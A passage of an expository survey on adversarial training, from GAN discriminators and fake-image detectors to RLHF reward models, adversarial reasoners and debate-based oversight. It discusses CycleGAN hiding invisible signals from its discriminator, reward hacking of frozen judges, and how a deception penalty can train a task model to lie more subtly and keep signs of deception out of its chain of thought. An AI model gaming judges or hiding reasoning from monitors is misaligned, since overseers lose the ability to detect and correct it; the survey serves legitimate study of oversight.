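| FFHQ (faces) | 10.70 | 7.86 | 2.67 | 2.66 | 2.60 |
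| AFHQv2 (animal faces) | 5.92 | 4.48 | 2.25 | 2.31 | 2.16 |
| LSUN bedrooms | 9.83 | 6.68 | 3.34 | 3.36 | 3.06 |
| ImageNet | 7.87 | 5.38 | 4.17 | 4.17 | 4.10 |

With four passes, the discriminator reduced the FID by 27 per cent on FFHQ and by 32 per cent on both LSUN and ImageNet. On FFHQ the gain shrank to 0.70 points at six passes and 0.01 at ten. Oganov and colleagues explain that matching the teacher is harder with fewer passes, which leaves more for the discriminator to correct. On Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, the gain was only 0.23 points at four passes.

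For the first three datasets, the discriminator had already been trained as part of R3GAN, so some of the benefit could have come from that earlier training. But for LSUN and ImageNet it started from scratch, and the gains were at least as large. The experiment still can't separate the effect of an opponent that keeps learning from the effect of adding a second measure of image quality.

Lin, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation*, gave the discriminator a much larger role. At ByteDance, they converted an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model that made images and videos in 25 steps into a generator that needs one. They first distilled it by squared error, which produced a one-step model with very blurry output. They then trained that model as the generator in a GAN, showing the discriminator both its output and real images and videos.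 The discriminator was another copy of the diffusion network, with added layers to produce a score, so the whole GAN had about 16 billion parameters.

Neither precaution against collapse was optional. Adversarial training collapsed when Lin and colleagues skipped the distillation stage, and again when they left out the gradient penalty. In the second case, the discriminator's loss quickly fell to zero and the generator produced flat panels of colour. They could not use the ordinary R1 penalty, because it requires the gradient of a gradient, which the standard software for such large networks could not compute. Instead they added slight noise to each real image x and penalised the change in the discriminator's score:

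(D(x) − D(x + noise))²

For small noise, the average of this quantity is proportional to the squared slope of the score, which R1 penalises. Even with the penalty, training did not settle. Lin and colleagues used the version of the image generator saved after 350 updates, before its quality began to degrade.

In a user study, raters compared pairs of images and had the option of stating no preference. The score is the percentage of comparisons the new model won minus the percentage it lost. Compared with the original model running 25 steps, the one-step generator scored +37.2 for visual fidelity, −13.1 for the structure of objects and bodies, and −8.1 for agreement with the text. For videos, it scored +10.4 for fidelity and −38.5 for structure. These scores reflect the whole conversion, not just the adversarial stage. Still, all seven competing one-step image models lost fidelity against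 their own originals, and Lin and colleagues credit their model's gain in fidelity to training on real images. Their original model often overexposed its pictures, and a student that only copied it would have learned to do the same. They suspect the structural errors arise because the generator has too little capacity in a single pass.

*SeedVR2* (2025) applies the same approach to restoring low-quality video in a single step, again with a discriminator built from a diffusion network.

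### Detectors from outside the training

Each of these generators trained against one discriminator. Researchers who examined finished generators by other means found faults that training had not removed, so a generator that succeeds against its own discriminator can still fail other tests.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, tested whether one detector could recognise images from many generators. (A CNN is a convolutional neural network.) They trained a standard image classifier on 720,000 images, half of them real and half from ProGAN, StyleGAN's predecessor. They blurred or compressed some of the training images so that the classifier would not depend on traces that ordinary processing removes. They then tested it on images from other generators.

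The table shows average precision, which measures how well the detector ranks generated images above real ones. A perfect ranking scores 100 and a random one scores 50.

| Generator | Trained with a discriminator | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN | Yes | 99.6 |
| StarGAN | Yes | 98.2 |
| CycleGAN | Yes | 93.5 |
| GauGAN | Yes | 89.5 |
| BigGAN | Yes | 84.5 |
| IMLE | No | 98.4 |
| CRN | No | 98.2 |

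StyleGAN2 came out after Wang and colleagues wrote the first version of their paper, and the same detector scored 99.1 on StyleGAN2 images without further training.

IMLE and CRN learn from a fixed measure of image similarity, so the traces are not specific to adversarial training. Wang and colleagues attributed them to building blocks that the generators share, such as the layers that enlarge a small image. Many of the generated images had faint repeating patterns in their fine detail. A discriminator might detect such a pattern but fail to remove it if the generator's layers keep producing it. For most generators, the detector's score was only weakly related to how good an image looked.

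The detector's success shows that years of improvement in how the images looked had not removed traces that an unrelated network could find. It doesn't show that the detector caught images the original discriminators would have passed, because, as Wang and colleagues pointed out, none of these GANs had trained to convergence and the generator never beats its discriminator.

The detector did no better than chance on photographs of faces that Wang and colleagues had altered with a warping tool in Photoshop. They also warned that a forger can generate many images and needs only one that passes. Hulzebosch and colleagues tested detectors of generated faces on unfamiliar generators, unfamiliar data and processed images, and concluded that such detectors were not yet robust enough for real use. A detector can have high average precision and still be unreliable in use, because average precision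 measures how well it ranks images, and a detector in use also needs a cut-off score that works for images of unknown origin. Both studies predate the diffusion models that overtook GANs.

### Objects that never appear

A detector finds faults in individual images, but a generator can also fail by leaving things out. Arora and Zhang's birthday-paradox test estimates how many distinct images a generator can produce but does not identify what is missing. In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) identified what was missing with a network that assigns each pixel of a photograph to one of 336 object classes. They ran it on 10,000 generated images and 10,000 real ones and compared the area each class covered.

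To summarise the differences, they computed a distance with the same formula as the FID, but from the areas of objects instead of Inception's features. For GANs trained on bedrooms, the results were:

| Images compared with real bedrooms | Distance |
|---|---|
| Wasserstein GAN with gradient penalty | 428.4 |
| ProGAN | 85.2 |
| StyleGAN | 22.6 |
| A second sample of real bedrooms | 5.57 |

StyleGAN was far closer to the data than its predecessors, but it still produced too few doors, wardrobes and people. ProGAN's bedrooms also had too few cushions, carpets and lamps. A ProGAN trained on churches produced too few people, cars and fences. Rarity in the data doesn't fully explain these gaps, because people were more common in the church photographs than some of the objects the generator did produce.

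These averages don't show whether the generator draws people badly or not at all. To find out, Bau and colleagues took real photographs that contained the missing objects and searched for the closest image the generator could make. Searching over the random input z failed because the generator had too many layers, so they searched over the inputs to its later layers instead. The whole generator can't produce any image that its later layers can't.

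In the reconstructions, the church generator left out the large human figure in the foreground and the bars of a fence. The bedroom generator turned a dining table with a white cloth into something like a bed with a white sheet. When Bau and colleagues tested the search on images the generator had made, it recovered them almost perfectly, so the omissions are unlikely to be failures of the search. That check is less conclusive for real photographs, which may be harder to search for.

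Leaving people out can help a generator's images pass the discriminator, because a badly drawn person makes an image look fake, whereas a church with nobody in front of it looks fine. Bau and colleagues detected the omissions by comparing thousands of images at once. StyleGAN's score and the diffusion models' higher recall suggest that better generators have since narrowed such gaps, but *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025), a survey, still describes a tendency to omit whole classes of object as characteristic of GAN generators.

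### Information hidden in a realistic image

CycleGAN, one of the generators in the detector study, adds cooperation to the usual contest. It learns to translate between two kinds of image, such as aerial photographs and street maps, without matched pairs to learn from. One generator, F, turns a photograph into a map, and another, G, turns a map into a photograph. Each has its own discriminator, which checks that its output looks like a real map or a real photograph. In addition, both generators train to reduce a reconstruction loss:

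‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖

Here x is a photograph and y is a map. The loss is low when translating an image and then translating it back returns the original. It is meant to make F produce the map that belongs to the photograph, since any realistic map would pass the discriminator.

Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps for *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (2017). They noticed that the reconstructed photographs included details that weren't visible in the generated maps. In one photograph, a white roof had a pattern of black dots. The generated map showed that area as plain grey, yet G put the dots back in the right places. When the researchers increased the map's contrast, they found a faint, fine-grained signal in the areas that looked blank.

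To locate the information, they added noise to the maps before G translated them back, and averaged the results over 50 photographs. Fine-grained noise with a standard deviation of only 3 brightness levels out of 256, too slight to see, disrupted the reconstruction almost as much as any amount of noise could. Saving the map as a compressed JPEG also destroyed the reconstruction. Smooth noise, which varies gradually across the image, had little effect. G was therefore reconstructing most of the details from the hidden signal, not from the roads and buildings visible on the map.

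Training rewarded the two generators for developing this code. Many photographs correspond to the same map, because a map does not record the colour of a roof or the position of every tree. A map without the code could not contain enough information to restore the photograph, but the reconstruction loss penalised every missing detail. The discriminator pushed F towards realistic maps, but not strongly enough to remove such a faint signal.

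Chu and colleagues also found that they could make G produce an aerial photograph of their choice by making invisible changes to almost any map. A map altered this way is an adversarial example, an input changed slightly to force a particular output from a network. The necessary changes shrank during training, which indicates that G was becoming more sensitive to the signals F was learning to send. In effect, the reconstruction loss trained F to exploit a weakness in G while training G to make that weakness worse.

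Chu and colleagues suggested giving each map an extra channel to carry the missing details, which would make the generators less likely to hide them in the visible image. They left testing this idea to future work.

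## Adversarial training of language models against learned judges

CycleGAN reduced its loss in a way its designers did not intend. Developers of language models face the same problem when they train a model to raise its score from a learned judge. That judge is usually a reward model, a network that scores written responses. It learns much like a discriminator, but developers normally freeze it before training the language model against it.

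### How a reward model differs from a discriminator

Reward models are part of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, a standard way of making language models helpful. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the usual steps:

1. The language model writes several responses to each prompt.
2. People compare the responses and choose the ones they prefer.
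3. The reward model learns to predict these preferences by giving each response a score.
4. The language model trains to write responses with high scores.

Step 4 involves far too many responses for people to judge, so the reward model stands in for them. For a prompt x with a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) gives the reward model's loss as

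−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Here r is the score, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) turns the difference between two scores into a probability. The loss is 0.13 if the preferred response scores 2 points higher than the other, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower.

R3GAN's relativistic discriminator uses the same formula, apart from the direction of the score, with a real image in place of the preferred response and a generated image in place of the rejected one. One important difference is that a discriminator's labels are free and always correct, while a reward model's labels record people's opinions, which cost money to collect and can be wrong. Another is that a discriminator keeps learning as the generator changes, whereas a reward model usually stays fixed while the language model trains.

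Generating text instead of images also changes how the generator learns. Early text GANs struggled because the discriminator's gradients can't pass back through the step that chooses each word. RLHF instead uses a policy gradient, which raises the probability of responses that score well and lowers the probability of those that score badly. The language model therefore gets one number for a whole response, whereas an image generator gets a gradient for every pixel.

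### The link through imitation learning

A closer mathematical connection between discriminators and reward models comes from imitation learning, where a system learns to act from an expert's demonstrations. One approach, inverse reinforcement learning, first works out what reward would explain the expert's behaviour and then trains the system to pursue it. Ho and Ermon's generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), from 2016, trains a discriminator to tell the expert's behaviour from the learner's. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) summarises GAIL as using this discriminator as the learner's reward.

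Finn and colleagues showed in the same year that such a discriminator can contain an explicit reward function. Suppose the expert produces behaviour y with probability e^(r(y))/Z, where r is an unknown reward and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The learner produces y with probability q(y). Putting both into the formula for the optimal discriminator gives

D(y) = (e^(r(y))/Z) / (e^(r(y))/Z + q(y))

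and the logit of D is

r(y) − log Z − log q(y)

A language model assigns a probability to each response, unlike an image GAN's generator, which assigns none to its images. This means q(y) is known, and training the discriminator amounts to fitting r. A learner that raises the average logit increases both its reward and its entropy, which is the average of −log q(y) and measures variety. Once the learner matches the expert, the logit is zero everywhere.

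The term −log q(y) lowers the score of anything the learner produces too often. A frozen reward model has no such term, so a language model can maximise its score by always giving the highest-scoring response. RLHF often compensates by penalising the KL divergence between the language model and its initial version.

### What happens when the judge stays frozen

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a language model trains for too long against a frozen judge. Human labels would have cost too much for the number of measurements they needed, so they let a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters define true quality. The experiment had four stages:

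1. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher.
2. Gao and colleagues trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of these labels. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
3. They optimised a language model from the GPT-3 family against one proxy at a time, without using the gold model.
4. They scored the resulting responses with both the proxy and the gold model.

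They used two optimisation methods, reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling leaves the language model unchanged but generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

One of their sample questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 candidate answers, a small proxy selected "A sponge". From 100, it selected an answer about a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score from 0.48 to −0.34. Results for single questions are noisy, however. From 30,000 candidates, the proxy selected an answer about a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55.

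To describe the average pattern, Gao and colleagues measured how far optimisation had moved the responses from those of the initial model. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 for 10 candidates and 5.9 for 1,000. Writing d for the square root of the divergence, they fitted these curves to the gold score, starting from zero:

Best-of-n: d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

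The coefficients α and β depend on the method and the proxy. Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives its peak. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using results with up to 1,000 candidates, then found that it still fit with up to 60,000. They acknowledged that the reinforcement-learning curve probably fails near the start, where its slope is infinite.

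Part of the gap between the two scores is noise. If the proxy's score were the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance, only half of any gain in the proxy score would be real. But the gold score would still rise, so this kind of noise can't explain why it fell. Gao and colleagues attributed the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped improving the answers.

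Larger proxies and more training data improved the gold score. Starting with a larger language model barely changed where the gold score peaked. Penalising the KL divergence had only the same effect as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues suspected this result was sensitive to their training settings.

Farnia and Ozdaglar saw much the same thing with image generators. When they froze the discriminator, the generator's loss improved but its images deteriorated. The RLHF experiment is more controlled because the gold model gives an exact measure of what the proxy was supposed to predict. However, the experiment doesn't measure how far the labels differ from what people want. Gao and colleagues also warned that the curves might not hold for systems that can deliberately manipulate a proxy, which they thought their own models were too weak to do.

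Later work has found over-optimisation outside this set-up. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, lists stock phrases such as "Certainly!" among the signs of over-optimisation in early chat models. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports a similar decline with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. A fixed set of preferences can therefore cause over-optimisation even without a separate judge.

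### How much data a frozen judge needs

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the gold score depends on the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the best possible gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

The argument assumes that the quality of each response is an independent draw from a normal distribution. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses and provide no information about any others. The best of 2M draws is at most about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above the average, so no method can gain more than that from the data. A similar argument limits the gain to √(2K) standard deviations, because a policy that stays close to the original can't concentrate on the best responses.

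Aouad and colleagues tested the part of the rule that concerns data, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M) and recorded the highest gold score each one could reach. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in these peaks, log M explained 99.0 per cent, and √M explained only 80.3 per cent. The exact formula is therefore uncertain, but the returns clearly diminish. The full 500-fold increase in data raises √(log M) by only 40 per cent.

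By this rule, a developer who wants to double the KL divergence without running out of information needs to roughly square the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing responses rather than training a language model against the proxies, and they used no human labels. Their theorem sets an upper limit on the gain but doesn't explain why the gold score falls after its peak.

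### Replacing the judge during training

More data of the same kind makes a frozen judge better only slowly. The alternative is to collect new labels on the language model's current responses and train a new reward model at intervals. Gao and colleagues used their curve to predict the effect. If training covers a distance d in k equal stages, with a new proxy for each, the final gold score is

d(α − β log d + β log k)

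If α = 1 and β = 0.5, values chosen only for illustration, the gold score with one frozen proxy peaks at 1.36 when d is 2.72 and returns to zero when d is 7.39. Replacing the proxy once, halfway to d = 7.39, gives a gold score of 2.56 at that point instead of zero. Replacement does not remove the part of the gap that comes from noise, because the new proxy is just as noisy.

This prediction assumes that α and β stay the same for every new proxy and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues did not test it, and they expected it to fail if the stages became too short. The general idea has some experimental support. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes work by Abramson and colleagues in which repeatedly improving the reward model gave better agents than training it once in advance. The survey also reports that a reward model trained alongside one policy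 may not work for training a new one. Such a judge may be good only at catching the mistakes of the model it trained with.

### Generative Adversarial Reasoner

A judge that updates at every step, as a discriminator does, needs a steady supply of labels that people don't have to provide. Mathematics problems with known answers are one source. *Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) used them to train a language model, the reasoner, together with a discriminator that checks its reasoning.

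Their main reasoner was an open model with 7 billion parameters, and the discriminator was a smaller model of the same family, with 1.5 billion. They first trained the discriminator on judgments of reasoning written by a stronger model, o4-mini. Then they updated both networks together for 400 steps. A step goes as follows:

1. The reasoner works through a batch of problems and gives a final answer to each.
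2. A program divides the working into slices. It splits the text at natural breaks, then joins neighbouring pieces until a new line of thought begins or the slice reaches 320 tokens (words or parts of words).
3. The discriminator writes a brief analysis of each slice and marks it as sound (1) or unsound (0).
4. The reasoner receives 1 point if its final answer exactly matches the known answer, plus the average of its slice scores.
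5. The discriminator receives one reward for telling the reasoner's slices from slices of reference reasoning, using the original GAN objective. It receives another, with half the weight, when its slice scores agree with whether the final answer was correct.
6. Reinforcement learning updates both networks.

One slice of the reasoner's output contained the claim that every multiple of 4 is the difference of two positive squares. The discriminator rejected this because 4 is a difference of two squares only if one of them is zero. Checking only the final answer could not have located the error.

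The exact-match point limits how much the reasoner can gain by exploiting the discriminator. A correct answer always earns at least 1 point, and a wrong one never earns more than 1, however many slices the discriminator accepts. The slice scores therefore mainly rank correct solutions against each other and wrong ones against each other. They also give the reasoner something to learn from when all its answers to a problem are wrong.

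The discriminator's two rewards can conflict. When the reasoner produces a sound slice that leads to a correct answer, the GAN objective rewards the discriminator for scoring the slice low, because it is generated, while the agreement reward favours a high score. Without the agreement reward, the discriminator would learn only to recognise the source of a slice.

Liu and colleagues tested the reasoners on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition with 30 problems that year. The main reasoner's accuracy rose by 7.3 points, from 54.0 to 61.3 per cent. A second reasoner, with 8 billion parameters and trained against a discriminator of the same size, gained 10.0 points, from 43.7 to 53.7 per cent. The gains were smaller on easier tests. On MATH500, for example, the two reasoners gained 0.5 and 3.2 points from starting scores of 94.3 and 88.1 per cent.

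### How much the co-training adds

Those gains compare the finished reasoners with models that had received no further training. Liu and colleagues also removed parts of the method from the 7-billion-parameter version, which gives a better idea of what each part contributes:

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0 | 38.0 |
| Exact-match reward only | 56.3 | 40.7 |
| Plus a frozen general-purpose judge | 56.7 | 40.4 |
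| Plus a frozen judge trained to assess slices | 58.6 | 42.0 |
| Same judge, co-trained on answer correctness only | 59.4 | 42.8 |
| Same judge, co-trained on the GAN objective only | 60.2 | 43.3 |
| Same judge, co-trained on both | 61.3 | 44.3 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning accounts for 2.3 of the 7.3 points gained on AIME 2024, the frozen slice judge for another 2.3, and co-training for the remaining 2.7 (37 per cent). On AIME 2025, co-training adds 2.3 of the 6.3 points gained. Opposition accounts for only part of the co-training gain, since adding the GAN objective to a judge already co-trained on correctness raises the score by 1.9 points on AIME 2024 and 1.5 on AIME 2025.

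This tests co-training better than most experiments on image GANs do, because it compares a frozen judge with the same judge kept up to date. But 2.7 points is less than one problem out of 30, and the table gives no margins of error. Liu and colleagues believe the co-trained judge does better because it adapts to the reasoner's current mistakes. Extra data could also explain the gain, since the co-trained judge keeps training on reference slices and known answers that the frozen judge never gets. A judge trained on the same extra data and then frozen would help separate these explanations, but the table doesn't include one.

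In another experiment, Liu and colleagues used the GAN objective alone. They trained a discriminator to tell the reasoning style of Google's Gemini from that of DeepSeek-R1, then trained a reasoner against it without a reward for correct answers. The reasoner was therefore rewarded for resembling Gemini whether or not its solutions were correct. Before this training, ten human experts could pick out the real Gemini text 82.3 per cent of the time. Afterwards they could do so 55.9 per cent of the time, which is close to guessing. The reasoner was never shown any Gemini text and learned the style entirely through the discriminator, as an image generator in a GAN learns about its data.

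Without a final-answer reward, correctness depends on the quality of the reference reasoning. Liu and colleagues also tried training without this reward on mathematics, stopping the reasoner after three slices and using only the discriminator's scores. The reasoner reached 57.7 per cent on AIME 2024 after 6 hours of training, 3.6 points below the full method. Training with the exact-match reward alone reached 56.3 per cent after 16 hours. These comparisons cover only one examination. Liu and colleagues suggest using the discriminator-only version for proofs, where a program often can't check the result.

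### Other sources of ground truth

Generative adversarial distillation aims only to make a small student model imitate a larger teacher by training it on the teacher's responses. Ye and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*. It suits teachers such as GPT-5, whose internal probabilities outsiders can't see. In the procedure *SODA* (2026) outlines, the student first trains directly on the teacher's responses, and a discriminator learns to score those responses above the student's. The student then uses a policy gradient to raise its score while the discriminator continues to learn.

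Each response is labeled only by its source, as in an ordinary GAN, so the discriminator gets no information about whether the teacher was right. A student with 14 billion parameters became comparable to its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, on a set of chat prompts, as scored by GPT-4o. GPT-4o is also a learned judge, though not the one the student trained against.

The reward in this method changes with the student. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* shows that it depends explicitly on which student responses the discriminator trains on, as expected from the −log q(y) term in Finn and colleagues' formula. This dependence helps limit over-optimisation, because the discriminator can learn to penalise a phrase the student has started to overuse. It can also make the reward unstable, and the paper's remedy is to keep some comparisons in use from one update to the next.

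For puzzles, the known solution can help train both the solver and the discriminator. *DART* (Tran, Phung and colleagues, 2026) uses small networks, rather than language models, to refine a draft solution over many steps. These networks return a probability for every possible value in each part of the solution, so gradients can pass back from the discriminator, as they do with images. The discriminator learns to distinguish the solver's output from a copy of the known solution that has been slightly and randomly softened without changing the answer. The solver is trained both to raise the discriminator's score and to match the known solution.

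The table gives accuracy in per cent. The solvers trained on 9-by-9 mazes and easy chess puzzles, then attempted 31-by-31 mazes and harder chess puzzles.

| Training | Mazes, final step | Chess, best step | Chess, final step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known solution only | 73.9 | 80.8 | 0.9 |
| Small probability spread over wrong values | 98.2 | 79.3 | 0.1 |
| Randomly softened solution, no discriminator | 59.6 | 82.2 | 79.3 |
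| Randomly softened solution with discriminator (DART) | 99.9 | 84.8 | 11.1 |

On mazes, the discriminator made an unreliable method almost perfect. Individual runs varied widely, however. Without any softening, one solved nearly every maze and another stayed at about 48 per cent. Spreading a little probability over the wrong values worked almost as well as DART and needed no second network. On chess, the discriminator raised the best accuracy, but the solver then lost most of it as it kept refining. With a different training schedule, which prepares the solver for long runs, final accuracy was 83.5 per cent with or without a discriminator. Tran and colleagues did not try a frozen discriminator, so their results don't show whether it had to keep learning.

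In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) reversed the usual arrangement by freezing the language model that solves problems and training only the judge. The judge reads a solution, assesses whether it is correct, and writes advice, which the solver uses to try again. Xi and colleagues first rewarded the judge according to the result of the second attempt. This produced some judges that were too cautious and left wrong answers unchanged, and others that were too aggressive and led the solver to abandon right ones. Both types became better at recognising one kind of solution, correct or incorrect, but worse at recognising the other.

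They first trained the judge on whether its verdict matched the known answer, then added a reward for useful advice while keeping the first reward. For a model with 7 billion parameters, they report gains of 9.02 per cent on familiar tasks and 5.70 per cent on unfamiliar ones. Prover-verifier games also train a judge on known answers, but they add a prover trained to make the judge accept wrong answers.

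## Oversight by opposed AI systems in theory

A judge can be trained with known answers only on problems that somebody has already solved. Scalable oversight is meant for unsolved problems, where a weaker supervisor has to judge the work of a stronger AI system. Some proposals for it set AI systems against each other. The table compares two of these designs with image GANs and with self-play, in which a game-playing program improves by competing against copies of itself.

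| | Who opposes whom | Who judges | Whether the judge learns | What ties winning to truth or quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image GAN | A generator against a discriminator | The discriminator | Yes, throughout training | Labels that record where each image came from |
| Self-play in Go | A program against a copy of itself | The rules of Go | No | The rules define what winning is |
| Prover-verifier game | A prover that writes deceptive solutions against a weaker verifier | The verifier | Yes | Known answers to the training problems |
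| Debate | Two AI systems against each other | A person, or a model that predicts the person's verdicts | Not from the contest itself | The hope that lies are harder to defend than to expose |

In Go, the final score decides the winner, and anyone can count it. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2024), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras credit this easy check for the success of AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman at Go although no person could tell it which move to make. Few questions have such a check. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) treats any two-player zero-sum game as a debate about who wins it, but acknowledges that only a few problems take that form by default.

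In a prover-verifier game, the prover is rewarded when the verifier accepts its solution, which must be correct when the prover plays its honest role and wrong when it plays its deceptive one. The verifier trains on both kinds of solution, with the known answers as labels, so it has to learn which signs of correctness a deceptive prover cannot fake. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), the idea draws on interactive proofs in complexity theory, where a prover tries to convince a limited checker.

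In a GAN, the training program can label images automatically because it tracks where each one came from. But nobody has a dataset that marks which of a stronger system's answers are honest, because compiling one would require knowing the right answers. The program could still label answers automatically as human or machine, but a discriminator trained on those labels would reward the machine for sounding human, whether or not its answers are true.

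### A deception detector in a GAN loop

The most direct way to apply the GAN design to oversight would be to train a task model, which does the useful work, against a discriminator that detects deception. It could run as follows:

1. Designers collect tasks on which a deceptive answer scores higher than an honest one, and divide them into a training set and a test set.
2. The discriminator learns to spot deception from labelled answers in the training set.
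3. The task model attempts tasks from the test set. It earns the task's ordinary score but pays a penalty whenever the discriminator catches it cheating.
4. Both models keep training. The designers feed in a few test tasks at a time and never reuse them, so the discriminator cannot memorise them.

The discriminator might also read the task model's weights or its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Researchers would measure progress on a third set of tasks, which neither model trains on.

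The labels come from the designers, who know which answer is deceptive because they built each trap. This works only for tasks where people already know the honest answer, and in the hard cases of oversight they don't. The third set has the same limit, since it tests the discriminator on new examples of traps that people thought of, but not on deceptions that nobody anticipated.

The penalty can also train the task model to deceive more subtly. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.6, a deceptive one scores 1, and the penalty for being caught is 1. Honesty scores higher on average only if the discriminator catches more than 40 per cent of deceptive answers. If it catches 95 per cent of crude lies but only 10 per cent of subtle ones, training discourages crude lies but still rewards subtle ones more than honest answers. Reading the chain of thought gives the discriminator more evidence, but training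 then also rewards the task model for keeping signs of deception out of its written reasoning.

An image GAN is meant to produce fakes that its discriminator can't detect, whereas in oversight an undetectable lie is the outcome designers want to avoid. An image discriminator also gets a correct label for every new trick the generator learns, while a deception detector gets one only when the trick matches a trap that somebody has labelled. Adversarial training could still be useful against known kinds of deception, much as known answers helped train the judges of mathematical reasoning.

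### The rules of debate

Debate avoids the need for such labels by having the AI systems point out each other's errors. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set out these rules:

1. Two agents see the same question.
2. Each agent states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the debate and picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information.
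5. One agent's win is the other's loss, and each trains to maximise its chance of winning.

After training, the agents can stop at step 2, since training should have taught them to open with an answer that would survive a debate. Judging every training debate would take too much human time, so Irving and colleagues suggest that a model could learn to predict people's verdicts and judge most of the debates. This model would be a reward model, so debaters trained against it for long enough may exploit its errors, as the language models did in the over-optimisation experiments.

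Irving and colleagues illustrate the rules with a question about where to go on holiday. One agent, Alice, says Alaska, and the other, Bob, says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob until Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one agent can say nothing more to change the judge's mind. If Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, she loses, because Bob's reply was enough to defeat her original answer. A debate therefore follows a single line of argument instead of listing every relevant consideration.

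Another of their examples, counting prime numbers, shows how a debate can narrow a large disagreement to one step that the judge can check. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six. She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and Bob picks the half where her count is wrong. They then repeat this with that half.

| Range | Alice's total | Alice's count for each half | True count for each half | Half Bob picks |
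|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 9–12 |
| 9–12 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 9–10 |
| 9–10 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 9 |

The judge checks that Alice's two counts add up to her total in every row, and finally that 9 is 3 times 3 and therefore not prime. If Alice starts with a false total, at least one of the two counts must also be false, so the error persists at every step. Each step halves the range, so a debate over a trillion numbers takes about 40 steps.

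The proposal relies on the claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

### What optimal play can decide

To estimate how far debate could extend a judge's reach, Irving and colleagues replaced the person with a simple program, H. Its running time is polynomial, which means that it grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. They then compared the problems that H can settle with different amounts of help:

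- With no agents, H has to answer the question itself. It can solve the problems in the class P.
- With one agent, H only has to check a proposed solution. This covers the class NP, which includes many puzzles that are easy to check but seem hard to solve.
- With two agents and one statement each, Alice wins if she can make a statement x that convinces H whatever reply y Bob gives. In symbols, the condition is ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1, where q is the question.
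- With more statements, the condition alternates further between "there is a statement" and "for every reply". If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate covers PSPACE, the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

The theorem states that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in the debate gives the right answer. The proof is short because complexity theorists already knew how to write any PSPACE problem as a chain of alternating choices, and the debaters make those choices in turn. PSPACE includes the problem of playing Go perfectly when the number of turns is limited.

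*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that any problem such a debate can decide can also be decided by a version in which the judge looks at only a few places in the transcript. The number of places grows with the logarithm of the problem's size.

Both results assume optimal play, as the 2014 theorem about GANs did. In the prime-counting debate, Bob needs to know which of Alice's counts is wrong. For numbers up to 2^200, the debate takes only 200 steps, but the best known method of counting the primes takes around 2^100 steps, or about 10^30. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy and do not expect practical machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE. They also acknowledge having no solid argument that near-optimal play would be honest.

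### Obfuscated arguments

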